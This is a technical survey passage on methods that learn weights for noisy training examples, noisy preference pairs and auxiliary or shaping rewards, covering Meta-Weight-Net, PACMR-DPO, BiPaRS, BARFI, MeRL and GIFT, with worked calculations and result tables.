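Ren and colleagues tested the rule on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small images with 10 and 100 classes. In one setting, they changed 40% of the labels to random classes and used a trusted set of 1,000 images. In the other, they changed 40% to one fixed class and used a trusted set with 10 images per class. The table gives percentage accuracy on test images.

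| Method | Random errors, 10 classes | Random errors, 100 classes | Errors towards one class, 10 classes | Errors towards one class, 100 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 68.0 | 50.7 | 59.5 | 37.8 |
| Random weights | 86.1 | 58.0 | 69.5 | 36.6 |
| Plain training, then fine-tuning on the trusted set | 78.7 | 54.5 | 82.8 | 54.2 |
| Learned weights | 86.9 | 61.3 | 86.7 | 59.3 |

Random weights contain no information about the labels, yet on CIFAR-10 with random errors their accuracy was within a percentage point of that of learned weights. Ren and colleagues suggest that random weights act as a strong regularizer, which makes it harder for the network to memorize wrong labels. Learned weights had a much larger advantage when all the wrong labels belonged to one class. Even then, stopping plain training early and then fine-tuning on the trusted images reached 85.2% on CIFAR-10.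 Anyone testing a learned weighting should therefore compare it with random weights and with fine-tuning on the trusted set, since both take less computation.

### Learning a function from loss to weight

The one-step rule calculates new weights for every batch without using the old ones, so an example's weight can fluctuate sharply during training. In *Meta-Weight-Net*, Shu, Xie and colleagues (2019) proposed learning a function that converts an example's loss into its weight. The function is a small network with 100 hidden units and an output between 0 and 1.

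Older methods fixed this function by hand, and its shape varied from method to method. A high loss may mean that the label is wrong, in which case the weight should be low, or that the example is rare or difficult, in which case it should be high. Meta-Weight-Net learns the shape from the trusted set. At each training step, it makes a trial update to the model with the current weights, adjusts the weight function to reduce the loss on the trusted set after that update, and then makes the real update with the adjusted function.

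The adjustment uses the same inner products as the one-step rule, but pools them across examples with similar losses. Suppose ten examples in a batch have a loss of about 3. Eight have an inner product of −1 with the trusted gradient and two have +1. The total is −6, so the adjustment lowers the function near a loss of 3, and all ten examples lose weight. Pooling makes the weights steadier, but the function gives a hard, correctly labelled example the same weight as a mislabelled one with the same loss.

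Shu and colleagues found that the learned function gave more weight to examples with higher losses when some classes were rare, and less weight to them when 40% of the labels were random. On a million clothing photographs with labels taken from sellers' text, it gave the most weight to examples with moderate losses. The table gives percentage accuracy on CIFAR at three rates of random label error, with 1,000 trusted images.

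| Method | CIFAR-10, no errors | CIFAR-10, 40% | CIFAR-10, 60% | CIFAR-100, no errors | CIFAR-100, 40% | CIFAR-100, 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 95.6 | 68.1 | 53.1 | 80.0 | 51.1 | 30.9 |
| One-step rule | 92.4 | 86.9 | 82.2 | 73.0 | 60.8 | 48.2 |
| Meta-Weight-Net | 94.5 | 89.3 | 84.1 | 78.8 | 67.7 | 58.8 |

Both methods lost accuracy when there were no errors to correct, and the one-step rule lost seven points on CIFAR-100. Meta-Weight-Net also did worse when labels were switched mostly to particular similar classes. With 40% of labels switched this way, GLC beat it by 1.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 3.6 on CIFAR-100. GLC uses trusted data to correct the loss rather than to set weights. When errors follow a simple pattern, it may be better to estimate the pattern and correct for it directly.

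Later methods gave the weight function more information. *CMW-Net* (2022) lets the function differ between classes. Qu and colleagues describe two methods from 2026 that do something similar for preference pairs. MetaPO uses how a pair's margin has changed and fluctuated during training, and *Aligner, Diagnose Thyself* combines measures of consistency, difficulty and confidence. These inputs could help separate hard pairs from mislabelled ones if the two behave differently during training.

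### How the weights change during training

Zhang, Holtz and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Meta-Learning with Noisy Labels*, analysed a version of the method in which each example keeps its weight from step to step. The weights start at one half and stay between 0 and 1. With two classes labelled +1 and −1 and a squared loss, the change in an example's weight is approximately proportional to

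(its residual) × (its similarity to a trusted example) × (the residual of that trusted example)

summed over the trusted set. A residual is the model's prediction minus the label, and similarity here is the inner product of the gradients of the two predictions.

Suppose the model initially predicts 0 for every example. A trusted example with the label +1 then has a residual of −1. A training example with a similarity of 0.8 to the trusted example and the correct label, +1, also has a residual of −1. The product of the similarity and the two residuals is 0.8, so the training example's weight rises. If the training example has the wrong label, −1, its residual is +1, the product is −0.8, and its weight falls.

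Training has three phases in this analysis. In the early phase, the weights of correctly labelled examples rise to 1 and those of mislabelled ones fall to 0. In the filtering phase, the mislabelled examples' weights stay at 0 while the model learns the trusted examples. The final phase begins when the trusted residuals are nearly zero. If the trusted residual in the example has shrunk to −0.01 and the mislabelled example's residual has grown to 2, the product is only −0.016. Small approximation errors can then outweigh it, so the mislabelled examples' weights are no longer guaranteed to stay at 0.

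The proof assumes very wide networks, small training steps and data in which examples of the same class are always similar and examples of different classes are always dissimilar. Zhang, Holtz and colleagues relax the last condition somewhat, but preference pairs don't fall into classes in any obvious way. In an experiment with two classes of handwritten digits, the weights passed through the three phases, although the late drift was small.

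Overfitting the trusted set can do damage in the final phase. Once the model has memorized the trusted examples, their gradient contains almost no information about which training examples help. The one-step rule may be especially vulnerable because its weights add up to 1 unless they are all zero, so it can turn tiny, mostly random inner products into full-sized weights.

Zhang, Holtz and colleagues also trained Meta-Weight-Net in six settings, and its accuracy at the end of training was 4.5 to 11.7 points below its peak. On CIFAR-10 with half the labels randomly changed, accuracy fell from 85.6% to 74.5%, below the 78.2% they list for standard training. Ren and colleagues had found no need to stop early, and Shu and colleagues reported good results at the end of 40 or 60 passes through the data. Zhang, Holtz and colleagues were still lowering their learning rate after 100 passes, so longer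 training may explain the difference. Developers can guard against the decline by keeping a second trusted set that doesn't influence the weights and stopping training when performance on it falls.

### What weights can repair in preference data

Qu and colleagues adapted the two-level method to DPO. For one pair of responses, let q be the share of recorded labels favouring response a, and let g₊ and g₋ be the weights on labels favouring a and b. Weighted DPO learns the margin

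u* = log( q / (1 − q) ) + log( g₊ / g₋ )

Weights can therefore undo the effect of flips. In the running example with 20% flips, q is 0.74 and plain DPO learns a margin of 1.05 instead of 2.20. If labels for a get 3.16 times the weight of labels for b, the weighted odds are 0.74 × 3.16 to 0.26, or 9 to 1, and the margin is 2.20 again. Weights can also correct a reversed preference, as in the length-bias example, where q was 0.45 and a weight ratio of 11 restores the correct odds.

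Their theorem shows that the outer level would choose exactly these ratios under ideal conditions. The conditions are demanding:

- Whether a pair enters the training set or the trusted set doesn't depend on which response is truly better.
- Every kind of pair can appear in both sets.
- The outer loss uses the true preference rates, with no sampling error.
- The model can set the margin of every pair independently, and the weights can take any positive value for each pair and label.

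Under these conditions the outer level already has the true preference rate for every pair, so developers could train on the trusted data and ignore the rest. The theorem shows that the two-level objective has the right target, but not that a few hundred trusted pairs are enough to reach it.

Most real pairs also have only one label. If that label is wrong, a positive weight can reduce its effect but can't reverse it. The pair has no correct label to strengthen, so the correction has to come from similar pairs.

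### Replacing trusted labels with consistency

PACMR-DPO, which Qu and colleagues built on this theory, uses no trusted labels. A small network calculates each pair's weight as σ(au + b), where u is the model's margin in favour of the recorded label. The network computes a and b from u and the sum of the two implicit rewards. Initially, a = 1 and b = 0, so the weight is σ(u), as in Dr. DPO with τ = 1.

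The outer objective rewards the model for ranking two responses the same way when the wording of the prompt changes:

1. Translate a training prompt from English into Chinese and back, and leave the two responses unchanged.
2. Calculate the model's preference between the responses under the original prompt.
3. If the model gives either response a probability of at least 60%, treat that response as the better one. Otherwise skip the pair.
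4. Calculate the DPO loss for that choice under the rephrased prompt.

For example, if the probability of response a is 70% under the original prompt and 55% under the rephrased one, the loss is −log 0.55, or 0.60. If the probability under the rephrased prompt is 30%, the loss is 1.20.

This objective doesn't use the recorded label, so a flipped label can't affect it directly. Qu and colleagues checked the idea with models trained on the original labels. On TL;DR, a set of human comparisons of summaries, 71% of pairs passed the 60% threshold, and the model's choice matched the original label on 83% of those. On Anthropic's HH dialogues, 56% passed, and 76% of those matched. A model trained on heavily flipped labels would probably make worse choices.

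Consistency is also weaker evidence than a trusted label. A model that always prefers the longer response will give the same ranking however the prompt is worded, and if it does so confidently, its outer loss can be very low. The objective may expose unstable preferences learned from random flips, but it does not protect against a stable bias. Qu and colleagues tested it only with random flips.

### Making the gradients affordable

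Ren and colleagues estimate that their method takes about three times as long as ordinary training. It needs a pass over the trusted examples and a second-order gradient, which is calculated through the trial step, so software must keep that step's intermediate results in memory. Calculating each inner product separately is no easier for a large model, because one example's gradient for a 7-billion-parameter model fills 14 gigabytes at two bytes per number, and a batch of 32 would fill 448 gigabytes.

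PACMR-DPO estimates the inner products without storing any individual gradients. It calculates the outer gradient d once, then moves the parameters a small distance h along d in both directions and records each training example's loss:

g_i · d ≈ ( loss at θ + hd − loss at θ − hd ) / 2h

With d = (1, 0.5) and h = 0.003, the loss on the third example in the earlier batch falls by 0.0033 in one direction and rises by 0.0033 in the other. The estimate is −0.0066/0.006 = −1.1, as before. Two evaluations of the batch give the inner products for all its examples. Qu and colleagues further reduce the computing resources needed by using LoRA, which freezes the model and trains small added matrices, and by updating the weight network only every tenth step. This let them train a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on four consumer graphics cards.

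For classification, comparing features takes less computation than comparing gradients. Zhang, Holtz and colleagues propose a method that raises an example's weight if its internal representation resembles those of trusted examples with the same label and lowers the weight if it resembles those with a different label. On CIFAR-100 with 40% of labels shifted to related classes, the method reached 73.2% accuracy, compared with 53.4% for Meta-Weight-Net at its best point. It relies on classes, so it would need some redesign for preference pairs.

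### Results by flip rate

Qu and colleagues flipped 20%, 30% or 40% of the training labels and compared each method with plain DPO trained on the same flipped data. For each of 800 prompts, GPT-5.1 judged the two responses in both orders, and inconsistent verdicts counted as ties. The table gives each method's win percentage minus its loss percentage, so zero means it did as well as plain DPO.

| Method | TL;DR, 20% | TL;DR, 30% | TL;DR, 40% | HH, 20% | HH, 30% | HH, 40% |
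|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debiased loss | 33 | 41 | 41 | 25 | 33 | 22 |
| Dr. DPO | 44 | 52 | 37 | 40 | 44 | 24 |
| Fixed weight σ(u) | 44 | 53 | 37 | 45 | 49 | 20 |
| Learned weights, trusted set | 41 | 52 | 53 | 41 | 59 | 23 |
| PACMR-DPO | 48 | 53 | 50 | 45 | 61 | 24 |

The choice of prompts alone gives each figure a margin of error of about 5 points. PACMR-DPO clearly beat the fixed weight σ(u) in two of the six settings, TL;DR at 40% flips and HH at 30%, and was close to it in the others. A developer could reasonably try the fixed weight first because it needs no outer level.

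The version with a trusted set used 256 pairs for TL;DR and 512 for HH. It did about as well as PACMR-DPO except on TL;DR with 20% of labels flipped, where it was 7 points behind. Qu and colleagues suggest that such small sets may not represent the full range of preferences. Some of the trusted labels may also have been wrong, because they came from the original data and Qu and colleagues changed only those that three language models all judged wrong.

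The average weights show how well PACMR-DPO found the flipped pairs. The last column, calculated from the other figures, gives the share of total training weight that remained on flipped pairs.

| Data and flip rate | Average weight, correct pairs | Average weight, flipped pairs | Weight on flipped pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, 20% | 0.72 | 0.33 | 10% |
| TL;DR, 30% | 0.69 | 0.39 | 20% |
| TL;DR, 40% | 0.56 | 0.41 | 33% |
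| HH, 20% | 0.54 | 0.39 | 15% |
| HH, 30% | 0.54 | 0.40 | 24% |
| HH, 40% | 0.52 | 0.50 | 39% |

On TL;DR with 20% flips, the weights halved the influence of the flipped pairs. On HH with 40% flips, they barely changed that influence, yet PACMR-DPO still beat plain DPO by 24 points. As with RW-DPO and PLC-DPO, some of the improvement must come from something other than finding wrong labels. Regularization could be part of the cause, since random weights gave strong results on images.

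### Weighing old pairs against new ones

Preference data can mix offline pairs, collected before training, with online pairs, which developers sample from the current model and label during training. Offline pairs may have careful human labels, but their responses can differ greatly from what the model now writes. Online pairs match its current behaviour, but a reward model often labels them, and its errors end up in the labels. A weight for each pair, learned from a trusted set, could balance the two kinds of data.

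The one-step rule would tend to favour online pairs even if all the labels were correct. Suppose an offline pair and an online pair would move the model in the same useful direction. The model already ranks the offline pair correctly by a margin of 2.20, so DPO gives it a gradient weight of 0.10. The online pair has a margin of 0, so it gets 0.50. The rule's normalized weights are then 0.17 and 0.83. The real training step multiplies the gradients by these weights, so the difference in gradient size counts twice and the online pair has 25 times the influence of the offline one. Developers could avoid this double effect by dividing each gradient by its length before calculating the inner products.

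The balance also depends on the source of the trusted responses. If they all come from an older model, online pairs may have little in common with them and get low or erratic weights. The trusted set should therefore include recent responses, and developers may need to refresh it during training.

### What the trusted set needs

For images, a trusted set can be very small. Ren and colleagues found that accuracy was only about two points lower with 15 trusted images than with larger sets, and that it stopped improving beyond 100. With 1,000 images, ordinary fine-tuning did as well as reweighting. Preference data probably needs a larger trusted set, because one preference pair tells you less about another than one photograph of a truck tells you about other trucks.

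The size of the trusted set matters when examples are only weakly related. For example, suppose a flipped pair's inner products with individual trusted pairs average −0.1, with a standard deviation of 1. With 25 trusted pairs, the average has a standard error of 0.2, so the flipped pair has about a 31% chance of getting a positive weight. With 400 trusted pairs, the chance is about 2%.

The trusted set also has to cover the tasks that matter. Shu and colleagues assume that its classes are balanced and correctly labelled. If a preference dataset includes programming but the trusted set doesn't, the weights on programming pairs will depend on what those pairs share with the tasks the set does cover.

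Random mistakes in the trusted labels do limited harm at first. When margins are close to zero, a flipped trusted pair produces a gradient equal in size to that of a correct pair but opposite in direction. Flips at a rate e therefore multiply the average trusted gradient by 1 − 2e without changing its direction. At 10% flips, developers need about 1.6 times as many trusted pairs for the same precision. Flips matter more later in training. Even if every careful annotator would choose response a, 10% flips make the trusted loss lowest at a margin of 2.20, and the outer level will work against any larger margin.

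Systematic mistakes in the trusted set can reverse the weights. If a bias shared by the checkers changed the trusted gradient in the earlier batch from (1, 0.5) to (−1, 0.5), the three inner products would be −1, 0 and 0.9. All the weight would go to the example that the correct trusted set excluded. A biased outer objective is a larger problem than noisy training labels, because the method will give more weight to examples that support the bias.

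### Looking one step ahead

Even a perfect trusted set can give poor weights if the method measures only the effect of the next training step. Suppose a model's prediction is the product of two parameters, a × b, both start at 0, and the trusted answer is 1. Changing either parameter alone leaves the prediction at 0, so the trusted gradient is zero and the one-step rule gives every example a weight of zero. But an example that raised b to 0.5 would be useful, because raising a would then reduce the trusted loss. In practice, an example that teaches a prerequisite for a later skill can similarly get too little weight.

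Ren and colleagues note that, without normalization, the weights also change the size of the training step, and a one-step look-ahead can favour steps that are too small. Normalizing the weights solves this problem but doesn't help with examples whose benefit comes later. A longer look-ahead could identify such examples, but an exact calculation would have to keep the intermediate results of every extra step in memory.

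## Learning how much weight an auxiliary reward deserves

An auxiliary reward applies to every response, so a developer who doubts it may need a weight for the reward itself, not just for individual examples. Many methods for finding such a weight come from control problems, such as controlling a simulated robot. At each step, an agent in state s takes an action a and moves to a new state s′. Its return is the sum of its rewards, with a reward t steps away multiplied by γ^t. The discount factor γ is at most 1, and values below 1 make earlier rewards count for more.

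When the primary reward comes only at the end, developers often add smaller rewards along the way, a practice called reward shaping. A careless choice of these rewards can change which policy is best. For example, if a robot earns a point for every step towards its goal and loses nothing for stepping away, it can earn more by walking back and forth than by arriving.

### Potential-based shaping

In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell introduced a form of shaping that avoids this problem. Developers choose a potential Φ(s), which scores how promising each state is, and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step. Over three steps, the discounted shaping rewards add up to

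(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

Each intermediate potential appears twice with opposite signs and cancels. If the final state has a potential of zero, the shaping rewards total −Φ(s₀) whatever route the agent takes. Shaping therefore changes every policy's return by the same amount, so it doesn't change which policy is best.

Suppose γ = 0.9 and Φ is minus the distance to the goal. A robot three steps away that walks straight there gets shaping rewards of 1.2, 1.1 and 1.0. If it takes a step back first, it gets −0.6, 1.3, 1.2, 1.1 and 1.0. After discounting, both series add up to 3.0, so the detour earns no extra shaping reward.

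The same cancellation limits how much potential-based shaping can help. From any state s onwards, the shaping rewards add up to −Φ(s), so every action available in s gets the same bonus. Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023) prove in *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* that the expected policy gradient is therefore unchanged, and that shaping can make individual updates noisier.

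Suppose an agent chooses between two equally likely actions with returns of 1 and 0, and a single parameter controls the odds. Without shaping, the update is 0.5 after one action and 0 after the other, which averages 0.25. If Φ = −100 in that state, the returns become 101 and 100, and the updates become 50.5 and −50. These still average 0.25, but the agent needs far more samples to estimate that average. A good potential reduces the number of samples needed. With Φ = 0.5, both updates are 0.25.

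Potential-based shaping is of little use for the auxiliary rewards that language models usually receive. With γ = 1, potential-based rewards added along a response would sum to the same total for every response to a prompt, and GRPO would remove that total by subtracting the group mean. A length reward gives some responses to a prompt more reward than others, so potential-based shaping cannot produce it.

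### Learning a weight on a shaping reward

A reward that can change the best policy needs some other safeguard. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards*, take a shaping reward that may be wrong and learn how much to use it in each situation. The agent trains on

r(s, a) + z(s, a) f(s, a)

where r is the primary reward, f is the shaping reward and z is a learned weight. Their method, BiPaRS, has the same two levels as learned example weights. The inner level trains the policy on the combined reward, and the outer level adjusts z to increase the return from r alone.

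The outer-level update to the weight z depends on how a change in z would affect the policy. Suppose reinforcing one sampled action moves the policy's parameters in the direction (1, 0), the shaping reward for that action is 0.1, and the gradient of the primary return is (−2, 1). Raising z by δ then changes the primary return by αδ × 0.1 × (−2), where α is the step size, so the outer level lowers z. Unlike the example weights in the one-step rule, z can fall below zero, which turns a harmful reward into a penalty.

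Hu and colleagues offer three ways to estimate this effect:

- Explicit mapping gives the policy the current weights as an extra input, so the effect of changing them follows directly.
- Meta-gradient learning differentiates through the latest policy update, as in the example.
- Incremental meta-gradient learning also keeps track of how earlier weights shaped the policy. It has to store an entry for every pair of policy and weight parameters. With a million of one and ten thousand of the other, that is ten billion entries.

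Their simplest tests used CartPole, a simulation in which an agent pushes a cart to keep a pole upright for up to 200 steps. The primary reward was −1 when the pole fell and 0 otherwise. A helpful shaping reward gave the agent 0.1 whenever it pushed in the direction that straightens the pole. When the agent could choose only from a fixed set of pushes, PPO without shaping reached about 170 steps, and every method that used the shaping reward came close to 200. Learning the weight therefore added little when the shaping reward was good.

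The researchers then reversed the shaping reward, so that the agent lost 0.1 whenever the pole became straighter. Adding this reward directly kept performance low throughout training. When the agent could push with any force, the two meta-gradient versions of BiPaRS reached about 180 steps, close to PPO without shaping, while explicit mapping reached 130. The learned weights had become negative. A new policy trained with these weights learned faster than PPO alone and ended up performing better.

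Random shaping rewards between −1 and 1 were harder to overcome. With the fixed set of pushes, all three versions reached 150 steps, more than the other shaping methods but fewer than the 170 PPO reached without shaping. A useless reward hurts performance because the agent trains on it while the outer level is still learning to discount it.

A further CartPole test suggests starting with a single weight for the whole reward. When the shaping helped in every state or hurt in every state, one learned weight worked better and faster than weights that varied by state. The varying weights were better only when Hu and colleagues made the shaping helpful for a pole leaning right and harmful for one leaning left.

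The researchers also trained five robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo, with a shaping reward for using little force in the joints. This conflicted with the primary reward for moving well. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, the meta-gradient versions did far better than methods that used the shaping reward in full. Robots trained with the meta-gradient versions first reduced the force and then increased it, which suggests that the outer level took some time to detect the conflict.

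### Judging a reward by the finished policy

Gupta and colleagues give the outer level more freedom. It can change the weight of the primary reward and add a new reward of its own:

φ₁(s, a) + φ₂(s) r(s, a) + φ₃(s) r_aux(s, a)

Here r_aux is the auxiliary reward and the three φ functions are learned. The outer level also chooses the discount factor for the inner level. It maximizes

(primary return of the trained policy) − λ × (inner discount factor)

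where λ sets the size of the penalty. The penalty favours rewards that give quick feedback. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward ten steps away keeps 90% of its value, but with 0.5 it keeps only 0.1%. A policy trained with a low discount factor can do well only if the learned reward pays for good actions almost at once.

Their algorithm, BARFI, estimates how the finished policy would change, not just the next update. It relies on the fact that the inner gradient is zero once training has converged. Suppose a policy has one parameter θ, the primary reward pulls it towards 1, and an auxiliary reward with weight w pulls it towards 3. Training stops where

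−(θ − 1) − w(θ − 3) = 0

At w = 1 this gives θ = 2. If w increases slightly, θ must rise by half as much to keep the left side at zero. That moves the policy further from 1, so the outer level reduces w. For a neural network, the same calculation involves a system of equations with one unknown per parameter, and it assumes that the inner training has converged.

Gupta and colleagues tested BARFI on tasks ranging from small problems to high-dimensional control, with auxiliary rewards that ranged from helpful to harmful. They report that it consistently found good policies, while potential-based shaping often made performance much worse. Because the outer level uses only the primary return to evaluate policies, it can also compensate for flaws in the training algorithm. For example, they prove that a suitable learned reward can correct the bias that arises because the commonly used policy gradient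 omits part of the discounting.

### Telling real success from luck

Both methods treat the primary reward as fully reliable at the outer level. *Learning to Generalize from Sparse and Underspecified Rewards* (Agarwal, Liang and colleagues, 2019) studies a case where the primary reward is the same for a sound solution and a lucky one. The model writes short programs to answer questions about tables and receives a reward of 1 for a correct answer. Asked which nation won the most silver medals, it might write a program that finds the nation with the most gold medals. If the same nation won the most of both, the wrong program earns the full reward.

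Their method, Meta Reward-Learning (MeRL), adds an auxiliary reward that ranks the successful programs. It is a weighted sum of features, such as a program's length and how well it matches the names in the question, and it is zero for unsuccessful programs. Each training step has two parts:

1. Update the policy with the auxiliary reward on training questions.
2. Adjust the feature weights so that the updated policy would give a higher probability to successful programs on separate validation questions.

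The validation questions use the same fallible reward. The method works if lucky programs are less likely than sound ones to succeed on new questions. It can't detect a shortcut that works on the validation questions too.

The table shows the percentage of test questions answered correctly. MAPO is the reinforcement learning method that MeRL builds on.

| Method | WikiTableQuestions | WikiSQL |
|---|---|---|
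| MAPO | 42.9 | 72.4 |
| MAPO with broader exploration | 43.3 | 74.2 |
| Broader exploration, reward from Bayesian optimization | 43.8 | 74.2 |
| Broader exploration, MeRL | 44.1 | 74.8 |

On WikiSQL, 1.8 of the 2.4 points came from finding a wider range of programs and 0.6 from the learned reward. On WikiTableQuestions, the learned reward contributed 0.8 of 1.2 points.

Agarwal and colleagues used a maze experiment to measure how much room for improvement MeRL left. The agent had to follow written directions past traps, and its training data included routes that reached the goal while ignoring the directions. It solved 69.8% of test mazes with the plain reward, 74.5% with MeRL and 92.6% when the researchers removed those routes, so MeRL closed about a fifth of the gap. MeRL raised accuracy by 10 points on the 60 or so validation mazes, about twice its gain on the test mazes, so the learned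 reward had probably overfitted the validation set to some extent.

Bayesian optimization, the alternative in the table, fully trains a policy with one set of feature weights, records its validation accuracy, and uses the results so far to choose the next set. It can optimize any measure, even one without a gradient, but every trial needs another training run. MeRL takes much less computation and can change the reward during training.

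### Checking whether gradients agree

A cheaper approach doesn't learn a reward at all. Du, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), in *Adapting Auxiliary Losses Using Gradient Similarity*, compare the gradient of an auxiliary loss with that of the main one. Their measure is cosine similarity,

cos = (g_main · g_aux) / (|g_main| × |g_aux|)

where |g| is the length of a gradient. It is 1 when the gradients point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. The simplest rule uses the auxiliary gradient when the cosine is zero or positive and drops it otherwise.

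For a small step of size α along both gradients, the main loss falls by approximately

α( |g_main|² + g_main · g_aux )

Suppose the main gradient is (1, 0.5), so that |g_main|² is 1.25. An auxiliary gradient of (0, 2) has an inner product of 1 with it, so the main loss falls by 2.25α instead of 1.25α. For an auxiliary gradient of (−2, 1), the inner product is −1.5, so the main loss rises by 0.25α. Dropping every auxiliary gradient whose inner product with the main gradient is negative ensures that, to first order, the main loss falls at least as fast as it would without the auxiliary loss.

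Applied to the four responses to the remainder problem, the rule removes both auxiliary rewards. The correctness rewards were 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the length rewards were 0, 1, 1 and 0. Assume for simplicity that reinforcing each response moves the parameters in a separate, perpendicular direction by the same amount. Each reward's gradient then has one component per response, equal to that response's reward minus the group mean:

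- correctness: (0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25)
- length: (−0.5, 0.5, 0.5, −0.5)

Their cosine is −0.58. For the reward-model scores, the cosine with correctness is −0.14.

The rule gives no protection when every response in the group is wrong, because there is no correctness gradient for the auxiliary rewards to conflict with. Developers have to decide separately how to handle that case. Dropping the auxiliary rewards is safer if they are unreliable.

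Du and colleagues prove that their approach converges to critical points of the main task, where the gradient of its loss is zero. A critical point may be a poor solution, and it may not be a minimum. *Self-Supervised Generalisation with Meta Auxiliary Learning* (2019) describes the guarantee as convergence to a local minimum, which is a stronger claim. The guarantee also doesn't imply that training will be faster or reach a better solution than it would without the auxiliary loss.

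The first-order calculation can also fail for steps of realistic size. Suppose the main loss is ½(x² + 100y²) and the model is at x = 1, y = 0, where the loss is 0.5. The main gradient is (1, 0), so an auxiliary gradient of (0, 5) is perpendicular to it and passes the test. A step of size 0.1 along the main gradient alone reduces the loss to 0.405. Adding the auxiliary gradient moves y to −0.5 and raises the loss to 12.9.

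### Filtering a teacher's guidance token by token

One average over a whole batch can hide useful parts of an auxiliary signal. *GIFT* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) applies the comparison to each token. The primary reward is correctness, and the model is trained on it with GRPO. The auxiliary signal is distillation, which trains the model to match a teacher's next-token probabilities. The teacher is the same model with the reference solution in its prompt.

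At each token, GIFT calculates how GRPO and distillation would change the scores that the model gives to possible next tokens. It splits the distillation gradient into two parts. The parallel part, a, is positive if distillation supports the GRPO gradient and negative if it opposes it. The perpendicular part has length b and, to first order, doesn't affect the GRPO loss at that token. Each token then gets a score:

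- a, if a is negative
- b, if a is zero or positive
- 0, if the GRPO gradient is zero

Suppose the GRPO gradient at three tokens is (1, 0), and the distillation gradients are (0.5, 0.1), (0.2, 2) and (−0.3, 3). GIFT scores these tokens 0.1, 2 and −0.3. It ranks the second token highest because that token's distillation gradient has the largest perpendicular part among those that don't oppose the GRPO gradient. GIFT scores by the perpendicular part because GRPO could produce the parallel part by itself with a larger step. A cosine test would prefer the first token, whose distillation gradient adds almost nothing new.

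Training applied distillation to all eligible tokens for 10 steps, reduced the share linearly to zero by step 78, then used GRPO alone until it ended at step 96. Conflicting tokens lost distillation first. Li, Gao and colleagues report that by step 40 no conflicting tokens still received it, while 97% of non-conflicting tokens did.

The table gives average accuracy on three sets of competition mathematics problems.

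| Qwen3 model | Before training | GRPO alone | Best competing method | GIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | 51.7 | 52.2 | 53.2 | 54.3 |
| 4 billion | 74.7 | 75.7 | 76.9 | 77.2 |
| 8 billion | 76.7 | 76.6 | 78.0 | 79.0 |

It is less certain that removing conflicts caused the improvement. On the largest model, a version that never used conflicting tokens averaged 77.7, only slightly better than the 77.5 from distillation on every token. Choosing tokens at random averaged 77.2, and choosing them by cosine similarity averaged 77.6.

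GIFT's lead of 1.2 points over that strict version came entirely from AIME25, where it scored 71.1% against 67.1%. AIME25 has 30 problems, so the gap is about one problem, and the researchers give no error bars. They suggest that some conflicting guidance helps the model escape poor solutions early on, which is plausible, but the gap is too small to establish it.

The theory also covers only one token's scores at a time. A model uses the same parameters for every token, so distillation that is harmless at one position can change the probabilities at another. Li, Gao and colleagues state that their theorem does not extend to shared parameters or finite-size steps.

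### Changing reward weights during training

*Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents two methods, hypervolume-guided and gradient-based weighting, for adjusting the weights of several rewards while a language model trains. In the main tests, Qwen3-8B solved mathematics problems and earned separate rewards for accuracy, brevity and clarity.

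The hypervolume-guided method starts with weights that the developers choose. After each step, it checks whether the model has reached a new trade-off, one that no earlier version matched or beat on every objective. If so, it multiplies the total reward by a larger factor, which leaves the balance between the rewards unchanged. Under the GRPO formula given earlier, the factor should have no effect, because dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels it. The gains Lu and colleagues report with GRPO may therefore come from variation between runs or implementation details.

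The gradient-based method does change the balance. It gives each objective an influence score, which is the inner product of its gradient with the sum of all the objectives' gradients. It then multiplies each objective's weight by e^(c × influence), where c sets how fast the weights change, and rescales the weights so they add up to 1.

Suppose the gradients are (1, 0) for accuracy, (0.8, 0.2) for clarity and (−0.5, 0.5) for brevity. They add up to (1.3, 0.7), and the influence scores are 1.3, 1.18 and −0.3. With c = 0.5, equal weights of 0.33 become 0.42, 0.39 and 0.19. The weight for brevity falls because its gradient conflicts with the other two.

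In the experiment, the weight on brevity quickly fell to about 0.2 and the weight on accuracy kept rising. The table compares the results with those from fixed weights. Each cell gives accuracy, average length in tokens, and clarity, averaged over the versions of the model that offered the best trade-offs during training. REINFORCE and RLOO are other reinforcement learning algorithms.

| Weights | GRPO | REINFORCE | RLOO |
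|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, half on accuracy | 83.6%, 831, 94.8% | 76.4%, 1,375, 83.0% | 81.5%, 1,100, 90.5% |
| Fixed, equal | 83.0%, 861, 96.0% | 76.0%, 1,336, 85.0% | 82.0%, 847, 93.7% |
| Fixed, a quarter on accuracy | 83.5%, 842, 95.0% | 75.5%, 1,361, 82.5% | 83.0%, 824, 94.0% |
| Gradient-based | 83.6%, 650, 98.0% | 80.2%, 1,202, 86.8% | 82.0%, 701, 98.0% |

With GRPO, the learned weights matched the best accuracy and cut response length by about a fifth. They clearly raised accuracy only with REINFORCE. With RLOO, one set of fixed weights was more accurate. On average, the method reached its best trade-offs about six steps sooner, out of roughly 70. With Ministral-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, shortening responses consistently lowered accuracy, and neither method helped much.

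This rule is risky for a developer whose main objective is accuracy, because it treats accuracy the same as the auxiliary rewards. Suppose the accuracy gradient is (1, 0) and two auxiliary rewards both have the gradient (−1, 1). The three gradients sum to (−1, 2), so accuracy has an influence of −1 and each auxiliary reward has an influence of 3. With c = 0.5, one update cuts the weight on accuracy from 33% to 6%. Replacing the sum with the accuracy gradient would fix this, because an auxiliary reward would then have a positive influence only if it helped accuracy.

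### Cost, noise and delayed benefits

| Method | Main extra cost | Effect of noise | A benefit that comes later |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiPaRS, one-step version | Differentiating through a policy update | Weights follow errors in the estimated returns | Usually missed |
| BARFI | Finding how the finished policy would change | Poor estimates if training has not converged | Detectable |
| MeRL | A validation gradient after each update | Can overfit a small validation set | Usually missed |
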